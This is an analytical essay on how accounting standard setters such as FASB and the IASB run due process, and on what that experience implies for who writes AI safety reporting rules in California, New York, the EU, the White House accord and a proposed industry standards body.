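# Due process in accounting standard setting and its use for AI reporting rules

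## How accounting standards are made and what makes them legitimate

An accounting standard is a rule about what a company must put in its financial statements and how it must measure the amounts. The two best-known standard setters are private boards, not government agencies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes standards for the United States. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), based in London, writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) for the many countries that have adopted them. Each board has a published procedure, called due process, whose steps it must follow, or explain not following, before it issues a standard.

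The same steps could be used to set a common standard for a newer kind of report, the AI safety report. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish these reports on a model's dangerous capabilities, the tests they ran, the safeguards they applied and their decision about release. The rule-maker would face a problem that accountants have worked on for decades, which is how to learn from the companies that the rule will bind without letting them write it.

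Most standards are narrower than that problem suggests. On 9 September 2026 FASB issued one about investment funds that hold shares they are temporarily barred by contract from selling. As Mondaq's *FASB's New Fair Value Standard May Bolster Marketability Discounts In Estate Planning* explains, funds had to ignore the restriction and report the same value as a holder who could sell freely. Interested parties told FASB that this could overstate what a fund was worth and treat some of its investors unfairly. FASB now requires funds to take the restriction into account and to disclose the size of the discount in dollars. The case is small, but it follows the usual pattern, in which people complain that a number readers rely on is misleading and the standard setter gives the companies that produce it a new duty.

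### Why private rules bind companies

In the United States, the legal power to set accounting standards belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC may prescribe how companies present the financial information it requires. It has mostly left this job to accountants. According to *The FASB as a Standard Setting Body* (2016), an article in the Richmond Public Interest Law Review, the SEC implicitly delegated the power for four decades to committees of the profession's own association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and critics said it had abandoned a duty that Congress had assigned to it.

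FASB replaced those committees in 1973, and this time the delegation was explicit. That December, the SEC stated that companies filing with it must presumptively apply FASB's standards, and that it would not accept statements prepared on contrary principles unless it decided otherwise. FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) records that the SEC reaffirmed the arrangement in April 2003, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The AICPA had already recognised FASB in its own rules of conduct, and state boards of accountancy also treat its standards as authoritative, as Lumen Learning's *The Role of the FASB* notes. A company that ignores a FASB standard therefore faces objections from both its regulator and its auditor.

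The SEC has kept considerable authority over financial reporting, including how often companies report. According to Mondaq's *Q2 2026 Accounting Advisory Guide* (2026), the SEC proposed in May 2026 to let public companies report twice a year instead of every quarter, and in the same month FASB issued its first full accounting model for environmental credits, which covers how companies measure them.

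The SEC has also kept the power to withdraw its recognition of FASB. In 1996, after a FASB statement on stock options, an association of company finance executives put forward proposals for FASB's parent body, the Financial Accounting Foundation. The SEC saw them as an attempt to give reporting companies control of the Foundation, and through it FASB. The Foundation seemed receptive. According to the SEC Historical Society, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt threatened to revoke the 1973 recognition unless a majority of the Foundation's trustees represented the public interest. By July the Foundation had a new set of trustees, with a majority from the public and the users of accounts and a quarter from reporting companies. A comment procedure would not have stopped such an attempt, because it was aimed at the trustees, who appoint FASB's members.

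The IASB has no equivalent of the SEC to back its standards. *The IASB standard-setting literature*, Kabir's review of 75 empirical studies published from 2002 through 2023, points out that the IASB cannot enforce its standards and must rely on national regulators to accept and enforce them. The standards bind a company only where its jurisdiction has adopted them. Public authorities do have some control over the IASB, because a Monitoring Board of securities regulators approves the trustees of the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB and appoints its members. Still, a jurisdiction that loses confidence in the IASB can stop following its standards, so the IASB depends more than FASB on a reputation for fair dealing.

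### The parties and the steps

Four groups deal with the boards. Preparers are the organisations that must produce the report. Users rely on it to make decisions. In accounting they are mainly investors, lenders and other creditors, many of whom cannot demand information from a company directly and have to rely on what it publishes. Auditors check the report against the standard. Regulators enforce the standard, and some, such as bank supervisors, also read the accounts. For AI safety reports, the preparer is the frontier developer, and the users are a more varied group of regulators, insurers, business customers, researchers and the public.

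The board itself is meant to be independent of all of them. FASB has seven full-time members, whom the Foundation's trustees appoint for up to two five-year terms. The trustees also choose the chair, and in August 2026 they named Hillary Salo to take over on 1 July 2027 (Cohn 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*). The IASB has 14 members, and the full-time ones must cut all employment ties with their former firms. Kabir notes that FASB's two predecessors as American standard setters came to an end partly because they lacked independence.

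A standard on a major subject goes through roughly these steps. The order is the IASB's.

1. The board holds an agenda consultation, a periodic public request for views on which projects it should take up or drop.
2. Its staff research a reporting problem, and the board may publish a discussion paper, which sets out the problem and possible solutions before anyone drafts a rule.
3. The board votes in public on whether to start a project to write or amend a standard.
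4. It debates proposals and publishes an exposure draft, the full text of the proposed standard with questions and reasons.
5. Anyone who wishes sends a comment letter, a written public response, which joins the survey answers and reported meetings in the comment record.
6. The board or its staff run field tests, in which preparers or users apply draft requirements to real or realistic cases, sometimes before the exposure draft and sometimes after it.
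7. The board debates the proposals again in the light of the comments and decides whether they need re-exposure, a second round of comment on a revised draft.
8. It votes on the final text and issues the standard with a basis for conclusions, which gives its reasons and its answers to comments, and an effects analysis, which estimates the likely costs and benefits.
9. After the standard has been in use for some years, the board may carry out a post-implementation review to learn whether the benefits and costs are what it expected.

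FASB follows much the same sequence. Its decisions on a project are tentative until a formal written ballot, and FASB's *Summary of Board Decisions* (2013) says the board often changes the decisions in an exposure draft after hearing from the public.

### Three principles and three tiers

The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026) sets out these duties most fully. The Foundation's trustees revised it in April 2026, mainly because the Foundation now has a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes standards for reporting on matters such as climate risk. The Foundation says the revision leaves the process fundamentally unchanged and makes clear that both boards follow it. This is a useful but limited precedent for AI reporting rules. It shows that a procedure built for financial accounts can be applied to another subject without much rewriting,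 but not whether it works as well there.

The procedure rests on the principles of transparency, full and fair consultation, and accountability.

Transparency mostly means that the board does its technical work openly. The IASB discusses technical matters in public meetings, streams them live and keeps the recordings on its website. Staff papers normally go to members at least ten days before a meeting, and the public can read most of them. The chair or vice-chair may withhold all or part of a paper if publishing it would harm someone, for instance by revealing commercially sensitive information. At least once a year, the staff must report how much the board has withheld and why.

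Members may still discuss technical matters privately in small groups. The IFRS Foundation limits the size of these groups so that the members present could never block a document. On a board of 14, a draft needs nine votes to pass, so six members can block it and no more than five may meet privately. The rule guards against private deals among board members, but it doesn't limit how often a board or staff member meets with a particular company.

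In its 2011 rules FASB made a similar promise of openness, with due process activities open to public participation or observation.

Full and fair consultation requires the board to consider the perspectives of people affected by the standard anywhere in the world, but not to follow the majority. The IFRS Foundation tells its boards to weigh responses by the strength of their analysis and evidence, so a hundred copies of one letter should count no more than a single copy. FASB said more bluntly in 2011 that it would actively solicit views and weigh them carefully, but would then use its own judgment about whether the resulting information would be useful to make the decision.

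To be accountable, the IASB must analyse the likely effects of a new requirement, though it need not quantify the overall effect, and it must explain its decisions. It responds to comments in the basis for conclusions, and members who vote against a standard must publish their reasons. FASB promises to issue a standard only when the expected benefits exceed the perceived costs, but admits that reliable calculations are seldom possible.

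The Due Process Oversight Committee, made up of trustees of the IFRS Foundation, reviews the process behind every new standard before the board issues it. The committee may not reopen technical decisions, which is sensible if the board is to be independent. Its reliance on the board's own technical staff for information is more questionable. It works largely from papers in which these staff report whether the board took the required steps. The committee can ask for a check, but it does not currently intend to verify what the boards tell it, reasoning that they work in the open. That may be enough where many outsiders watch the meetings, but it would be a weak safeguard in a field where few do.

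FASB has a principle of neutrality, which has no counterpart among the IFRS Foundation's three principles. Neutral information reports economic activity "without coloring the image it communicates for the purpose of influencing behavior". Readers may act on a neutral report, but the board may not slant the report to make them act in a way it prefers. People who want AI safety reports chiefly as a means of changing what developers do would have to decide whether they accept that restraint.

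The IFRS Foundation also sorts the steps into tiers according to what happens if a board leaves one out.

| Tier | Examples at the IASB | If the board omits the step | Nearest equivalent at FASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Public debate of proposals; a draft open to comment; timely consideration of letters; a decision on re-exposure; consultation of advisory bodies on the work plan and major projects | It may not issue the standard | An exposure draft for formal comment, with a written ballot before the draft and another before the final standard |
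| Comply or explain | A discussion paper, a consultative group, public hearings and fieldwork | It must give its reasons to the oversight committee | Advisory groups, research projects and public forums |
| Optional | Extra consultation documents; review of the drafting by outsiders | Nothing follows | Other outreach at the board's discretion |

The matches in the last column are approximate, because FASB's 2011 statement of its principles contains no such ranking. The ranking matters most in its middle tier, the comply-or-explain steps. The board can skip a field test on a trivial amendment, but it must say so when it skips one on a major standard. The weakness is that a hurried board can justify skipping fieldwork and hearings, which are the steps most likely to bring in evidence from outside the comment letters.

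FASB and its trustees have changed the American procedure since 2011. The chair used to set the agenda after consulting colleagues, but in 2013 the trustees gave that decision to a majority of the board, according to *New agenda process seeks transparency for FASB, GASB* (Journal of Accountancy, 2013). The Trusted Professional, a publication of New York's society of accountants, reports that the trustees more recently added a procedure for complaints about due process, after an investor committee that advises the SEC called for FASB to be more responsive to investors. FASB has needed only a simple majority to pass a standard since 2002, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*, whereas the IASB needs a larger majority.

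### What legitimacy means

For the purpose of judging its procedure, a standard setter is legitimate when it meets three conditions. First, it has sufficient authority, meaning that someone with the legal power to impose the rules has recognised it and could withdraw that recognition. Second, it follows a fair procedure, in which the people a standard affects can learn of it in time, put their case and get a reasoned answer. Third, its results are defensible, meaning that the board can use the standard's stated purpose and the evidence to justify it to people who did not get what they asked for.

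The three-part test goes back to Steven Johnson and David Solomons, who applied a similar test to FASB in *Institutional legitimacy and the FASB* (1984). In *Legitimating Transnational Standard-Setting* (2011), Alan Richardson and Burkard Eberlein examined the harder case of the IASB, a board whose rules apply across borders and which no single state backs.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. The AICPA's committees had the SEC's tacit authority for forty years, and critics still thought the arrangement improper. The IASB could run a flawless consultation and still produce a standard that no jurisdiction adopts. A board with full authority and an open procedure could fail on results by issuing a standard so vague that readers learn nothing from the reports. That last failure is the hardest to catch because the board would have completed every required step.

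A standard setter's legitimacy depends partly on whether the people under its rules accept it. Bamber and McMeeking (2016), in *An examination of international accounting standard-setting due process*, warn that a lack of fairness, real or perceived, could damage confidence in the procedure and eventually the IASB's "cognitive legitimacy", which is roughly the state in which nobody seriously asks why this board and not another should write the rules. But acceptance alone is a poor test of legitimacy, and Kabir's theory shows why. He assumes that boards, like companies, look after their own interests, and that the IASB's ultimate aim is to survive and see its standards used worldwide. A board with that aim will usually keep its distance from every group, because capture by one would lose it the support of the others. It will also have reason to give way when a group strong enough to end it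 objects. That group's acceptance is then little evidence that the procedure was fair.

Kabir finds that the IASB has generally kept its independence, that no single group has systematically captured it, and that it often amends proposals after hearing objections. He also reports shocks to its legitimacy. However, the IASB answers to companies, audit firms and governments in dozens of countries, whose interests can offset one another. A board with only a handful of preparers, all in the same industry, would lack this balance.

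### How a fair procedure can favour those who can afford it

Both boards' rules allow a pensioner to comment on a draft, but the effort required stops her. A large company has employees to do this work, while she would have to find out that the draft exists, read a long technical document, work out how it affects the accounts of companies she has a stake in, and write an argument that a specialist will take seriously.

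Timothy Sutton put the point as a piece of economics in 1984. In Kabir's summary, parties lobby a standard setter when the benefit, adjusted for the probability of success, outweighs the cost. In symbols, a party takes part when

p × B > C

where p is the chance that taking part changes the outcome, B is what the party gains if it does, and C is the cost of taking part.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a good letter costs $20,000 to prepare and has a 2% chance of changing a draft. A company that would save $5 million from the change has an expected gain of $100,000, so it writes. A thousand investment funds would each lose $10,000 if the company got its way, for a total of $10 million, twice what the company stands to save. But each fund's expected gain from writing is only $200, so none of them writes. Even if the board reads the company's letter conscientiously, it hears only from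 the side with less at stake.

The funds could share the cost through an association, and some users do organise this way. Each fund, however, would do even better if the others paid. Preparers are also tempted to leave the work to others, but there are fewer of them, each has more at stake, and they must do much of the analysis anyway to apply the standard.

Studies of the IASB are consistent with this, finding that preparers tend to send the most letters and users the fewest. The IFRS Foundation acknowledges the risk and has its boards take extra steps to reach investors, including surveys, webcasts and private meetings. The board must also be satisfied that it has heard enough from investors to make an informed decision. The extra steps are the right kind of remedy because they lower C for the party that would otherwise stay silent, although private meetings are harder for outsiders to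 follow than letters on a website.

### Four signs of domination

A group dominates a standard-setting process when its position determines the outcome more than the merit of what it has shown does. Nobody can observe this directly, but an outsider can check four possible signs: the group's share of the letters, its share of private contact, its control of the evidence, and its share of the changes the board makes. None of these proves dominance, since preparers sometimes win an argument because they are right.

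The share of letters is the easiest to count. The IASB publishes the letters it receives, except for passages whose publication would do harm, and its staff can sort them by type of respondent. A plain count would understate frontier developers' share, because five companies can send only five letters under their own names, which would look negligible among two hundred. An accurate count must also include letters from the trade associations they belong to, the law firms and consultants they pay, and the researchers they fund.

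Private contact is less well documented. When an IASB consultative group meets in private, the Foundation posts a summary, and under FASB's 2011 rules the chair's quarterly reports to the trustees cover outreach meetings with stakeholders. A checker needs a log of who met whom, for how long and about which draft. The most useful figure is one side's share of all private contact, because a board that also meets users of financial statements privately, as the IASB does with investors, may be correcting an imbalance in the comment letters.

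Control of the evidence is harder to measure, and for AI it may matter most. Boards are told to weigh arguments by their evidence, which protects them against letter-writing campaigns but also favours whoever holds the evidence. In accounting that is often the preparer. The IFRS Foundation acknowledges that preparers have an advantage over users in developing information, and a field test on actual contracts needs a company willing to share them. Users of accounts can still provide evidence about how they read a report and what they could not find in it. A frontier developer owns the model, many of the test results and the records of what went wrong inside the company. If it tells a board that a certain disclosure would be unworkable or dangerous, outsiders may be unable to check. One practical way to measure this control is to list the factual claims a board relies on in its basis for conclusions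 and count how many someone other than a preparer could have checked.

A checker can find the share of changes a group won by comparing the exposure draft with the final standard and tracing each change to the people who asked for it. Bamber and McMeeking used a similar method to study the IASB. They coded and weighted the content of comment letters, then tested whether the board accepted some groups' proposals more often than others' and whether it discussed their comments. Accounting firms appeared to have significantly less influence than other parties. The IASB reacted less favourably to proposals from the United Kingdom and was more likely to discuss comments from the United States. Experienced commenters with plenty of expertise can therefore have less influence than others, which is a good reason not to infer influence from the number of letters.

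A board can accept the same proportion of requests from each group, however, and still move a standard towards one of them. Suppose preparers ask for 60 changes and users for 10, and the board grants half of each. The acceptance rates are identical, but preparers have won 30 of the 35 changes, or 86%, and the final standard has moved a long way towards them even though every decision was fair. A checker therefore needs both the acceptance rate, to see whether the board treats requests alike, and each group's share of the accepted changes, to see where the standard has ended up. Someone also has to judge which of the 30 changes reduced the information users receive, since some may be corrections of wording that users would welcome too. Neither figure counts requirements that the board left out of the draft because it expected preparers to oppose them.

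## Who writes AI safety reporting rules now, and whom they consult

AI safety reporting has no counterpart to FASB or the IASB. As of late 2026, what a frontier developer must report mostly depends on a California statute and a European code of practice. A New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The OECD has piloted a common reporting form, and NIST, the US standards institute, has circulated early drafts of AI standards, but neither is binding. Only the European code went through a procedure that an accountant would recognise as due process.

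### State laws that leave the substance to developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. As Mayer Brown's *California enacts SB 53* explains, a developer must post a report on its website before it makes a new frontier model available to others. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework", their general plan for managing catastrophic risk. According to ZwillGen (2025), they must update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a company that doesn't comply.

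The statute lists the subjects companies must cover but leaves most of the substance to them. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides that a capability has become dangerous, but the state sets no threshold. When it reports on a new model, it has to summarise the risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, but no rule prescribes the tests or a common format. The financial equivalent would be a law that let every company choose its own accounting methods as long as it described them. An insurer reading two developers' reports may find that they tested for the same danger in ways that can't be compared.

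A serious argument for this approach starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026): AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad practice, while late ones leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. It relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the results, and it gives government bodies the means to check. That was a reasonable choice for 2025. The drawback is that the companies write the first version of every reporting practice, and whoever later drafts a common standard will start from what they wrote. Counting comment letters would capture none of that influence, because it occurs before there is a draft to comment on.

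California consulted the public on the principles behind its reporting rules, but not on the wording of the reports. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cites testimony at legislative hearings and the California Report on Frontier AI Policy as the sources for its findings. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned that report from outside experts in 2024, after he vetoed a stricter bill. The experts published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks and finished in June. Anyone who cared about a particular disclosure had to follow the bill itself through the legislature.

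From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The law lists academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies among those the department should hear from, but it does not mention insurers, business customers or the public, who are among the most likely users of the reports.

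On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that California, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would report more kinds of incident. The state has already passed one law on organisations that verify AI systems and another on a registry of AI auditors. Newsom's advisers included the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Rob Reich, and the newspaper's account mentions no public comment period. The recommendations are not yet law. If the legislature adopts them, someone in California will have to write the standards and will need a procedure for doing so.

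New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours instead of the 15 days California generally allows. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office may matter more than the deadline because it can make regulations. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and take comments before adopting it, so whatever the office chooses to regulate would go through a step similar to an exposure draft. Illinois' SB 315 adds an annual audit. The Illinois legislature lets anyone file a short form for or against a bill, but these forms record little about people's reasons.

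Legislatures are open to everyone in principle, but they keep poor records of private lobbying. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. The allegation comes from a campaign against the company, and outsiders cannot easily test it. A full comment record would let anyone compare what Anthropic asked for with what changed in the bills.

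### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The one-page accord isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and other executives attended the meeting but didn't sign.

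Each signatory commits to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and to name an independent committee of its board to receive reports from both. The accord gives regulators, customers and the public no right to see these reports, so the company is both the preparer and the user of its safety reporting.

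It also leaves the standards to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. Instead, the signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

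Those meetings may be the most important part. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the clause could allow competitors to discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the government would need to give such permission. A lawsuit already accuses four of the signatories of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. If rivals agree on standards in private, published agendas and drafts would help the public judge the standards and help the companies show that they hadn't agreed on anything else.

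The federal government may yet write its own rules. The accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. In October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risk and assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up ways to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

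### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties where a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act states these duties broadly, and a code of practice fills in the detail. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, but outsiders wrote the code.

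On 30 July 2024 the Office invited people to take part and opened a public consultation, which drew almost 430 responses. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary meeting on 30 September. They included model providers, companies that build products on those models, trade associations, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and independent experts. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, whom the Commission chose for their expertise and independence, ran four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and companies' internal governance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Marta Ziosi, who later worked on the Carnegie study of California's law, was a vice-chair for risk assessment.

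The chairs published three drafts:

- The first came out on 14 November 2024. It was openly incomplete, and participants had two weeks to comment in writing.
- The second followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January 2025.
- The third appeared on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March.

Anyone could read these drafts, but the official comment channel was for registered participants. The working groups also met between drafts to discuss them. The chairs missed the Act's 2 May 2025 deadline for the code and published the final text on 10 July, without releasing a fourth draft for comment. The IASB would have had to decide in public whether the changes since March called for re-exposure.

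The first draft of the safety and security part named six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final text requires every signatory to treat four risks as systemic: those weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research and discrimination are no longer listed separately, although a provider may still have to consider them when it looks for other systemic risks. The chairs also cut the safety and security commitments from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text, partly by merging them.

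The final text requires a signatory to give the AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk, normally before the model goes on the market. The report must draw on independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The signatory must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office is therefore the main user of the reports, and most other readers depend on it to read the reports well on their behalf.

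The loudest complaint about the procedure was that the chairs held separate workshops with the model providers, in addition to the plenaries and working groups. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, published a report arguing that these workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. The groups said civil society participants often had little to do in the large online meetings except vote for questions they wanted answered. This is plausible, since hundreds of people were on each call.

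Before drafting began, the Commission argued that the chairs needed to hear from providers in each round because these companies would have to apply the code. That is a fair reason to meet them, and accounting boards also meet preparers privately. The AI Office promised to share minutes of the workshops with everyone in the plenary, but minutes let other participants see what providers said without giving them the same chance to argue with the chairs. A parallel series of small workshops for users would have addressed the complaint better.

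It is harder to tell whether the access changed the result. Civil society groups objected to the demotion of discrimination, and a shorter list of compulsory risks means less work for providers. Yet several of the chairs had long worked on catastrophic risks and may have preferred the shorter list on its merits. Not all the providers liked the text either. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A basis for conclusions would have helped, because the code's recitals state its principles but don't discuss the objections that the chairs rejected. As a result, a reader can't tell which argument prevailed.

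Australia may be the next to legislate. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for a law covering safety frameworks that companies must adopt and publish, independent evaluation of models, and rapid reporting of incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says the definitions, thresholds and penalties are still to be settled through consultation and drafting.

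| Rule | Who decides the content | Public consultation | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The legislature sets topics; each developer sets its own thresholds and tests | Hearings; comments on an earlier expert report | New legislation, with yearly advice on definitions from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The legislature, then an office in the Department of Financial Services | Hearings; normally comments on proposed regulations | New legislation or regulations |
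| Illinois, SB 315 | The legislature | Hearings; short forms for or against the bill | New legislation |
| White House accord | The six signatories | None reported | Regular meetings of the signatories; perhaps legislation |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs, subject to the Commission's approval | Three public drafts; nearly 1,000 participants; separate provider workshops | Reviews that the AI Office organises |
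| Australia, planned AI Standards | The government | Promised, with details to come | Companies would have to respond to updated standards |

### The authority that the developers are planning

The companies have also proposed a standards body of their own. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, and the SEC supervises it.

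Under Hassabis's plan, as TechCentral describes it, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and deception. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, any frontier model sold in the United States would have to pass them, wherever its developer came from. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would have to pay for scarce talent and large amounts of computing.

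The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so. Amodei supported the general direction but had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said that comparable international bodies had worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. He said, "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." He also warned that a process confined to the companies would solve the companies' problems while letting governments appear to be acting.

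OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

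In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, 李 (Li Jia) says that the federal plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. The new authority would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, support outside testing before release and set qualifications for auditors. Its founders have not decided whether it should run tests itself.

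The three companies would, however, have the authority set the criteria for which models need assessment. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round, but could come under the authority's standards later if their models become capable enough. The three companies would therefore be writing the criteria for when competitors have to follow the other rules they write. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but questions who should draft them and who would benefit. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but his company would also be a preparer under such rules, and an accounting standard setter would have to hear him.

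Li names Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden, among those the working group has discussed for senior posts. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the independent evaluator METR. The group had not approached some of the people on the list. Choosing respected people could help, but it cannot substitute for rules about who appoints them, who can remove them and whom they must consult, and the reports describe no such rules.

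As of late November 2026 there was no confirmed launch. The September reports don't describe any procedure for public comment, which isn't surprising while a chief executive is still being chosen. But if the body writes its first standards before it has a procedure, it will be under pressure to defend them afterwards.

### The case for an independent board

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants a body closer to FASB. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that a new AI regulator could not be independent of the president, because a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*, left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answering to the White House. Companies already publish frameworks, describe their models and let some outsiders test them before release, he writes, but nobody independent checks that the companies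 followed their own procedures. California now has a law to register auditors, and Gadinis asks what standard those auditors would inspect against. He proposes that an independent board write one and that auditors verify compliance.

Gadinis's model is the history of the IASB. The accounting profession created its predecessor, the International Accounting Standards Committee, in 1973, and it remained, in his word, a "club" for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the new board's full-time members gave up their ties to their firms and drew salaries from a foundation that they did not control. In 2009 public authorities gained a formal role through the Monitoring Board. It approves only the trustees, though Gadinis says that it has a veto over who sits on the standard-setting board.

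This history supports his design, but the club reformed because the SEC could withhold something the club wanted. The three companies planning the new authority have no comparable regulator above them. His premise that the president controls the federal agencies makes this worse, because the president would then also control the SEC, whose recognition FASB depends on. A private board would still have some protection, since a president would have to withdraw recognition openly instead of quietly replacing an official. But a private AI board first needs a public authority to recognise it. California, New York or the EU could perhaps do so by accepting reports that follow the board's standard, and refusing them if the developers took control of the board.

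Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy are more worried about funding. In July 2026, before the plan lost its federal supervisor, they argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that defining "safe" and "tested" should be kept separate from providing shared testing equipment and from evaluating particular models. Companies could pay for the equipment but should not fund the definitions, because "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the standards that will govern it. They compare a body funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the issuers whose debt they rated.

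FASB's experience suggests that this may be stricter than necessary. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, public companies have funded FASB through a compulsory fee. The money still comes from preparers, but a company can't withhold it when it dislikes a draft. A compulsory fee would be harder to arrange for AI, because someone with legal power has to impose it and five companies sharing the bill would each notice their part. It may still be easier to set up than finding a large, permanent supply of neutral money. A voluntary subscription from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the worst of these options.

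The Council paper also doubts that public members permanently protect a board. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry, yet the paper reports concerns about "composition drift", in which public members' interests change over time and the board's attention shifts with them. Counting seats at appointment would not reveal this drift.

### Few preparers, scattered users and private evidence

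An AI rule-maker could not count on the offsetting interests that help the IASB stay independent. There are few frontier developers, and each has a lot at stake. Six companies signed the White House accord at one sitting. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion. A disclosure rule that lowered this value by a thousandth of one per cent would cost its shareholders $15 million. If a well-prepared comment had a one in ten chance of removing the rule, the company could spend up to $1.5 million on it and still expect to come out ahead. No university department or consumer group has a comparable incentive to comment.

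Even a handful of preparers can disagree. In 2026 Amodei wanted a federal agency, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body, and Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the federal plan. Such disagreements are useful to a rule-maker. If one developer says a disclosure is impossible and another already makes it, the board learns something that no outside expert could have told it. A joint submission from a trade association would hide the difference, so the board has good reason to ask each developer to answer separately.

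Users of AI safety reports differ from one another much more than investors do. Investors mostly want to know about future cash, and a large profession of analysts points out what is missing from the accounts. A regulator reading an AI safety report may want the details of a biological weapons test, while a hospital buying the model wants to know how it fails in ordinary use and an insurer wants to know how often incidents occur. The Council proposal warns that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Many of the people at risk have no dealings with the developer. TechCentral observes that nothing in Hassabis's framework would give South Africa, or any other African country, a say in which models reach it.

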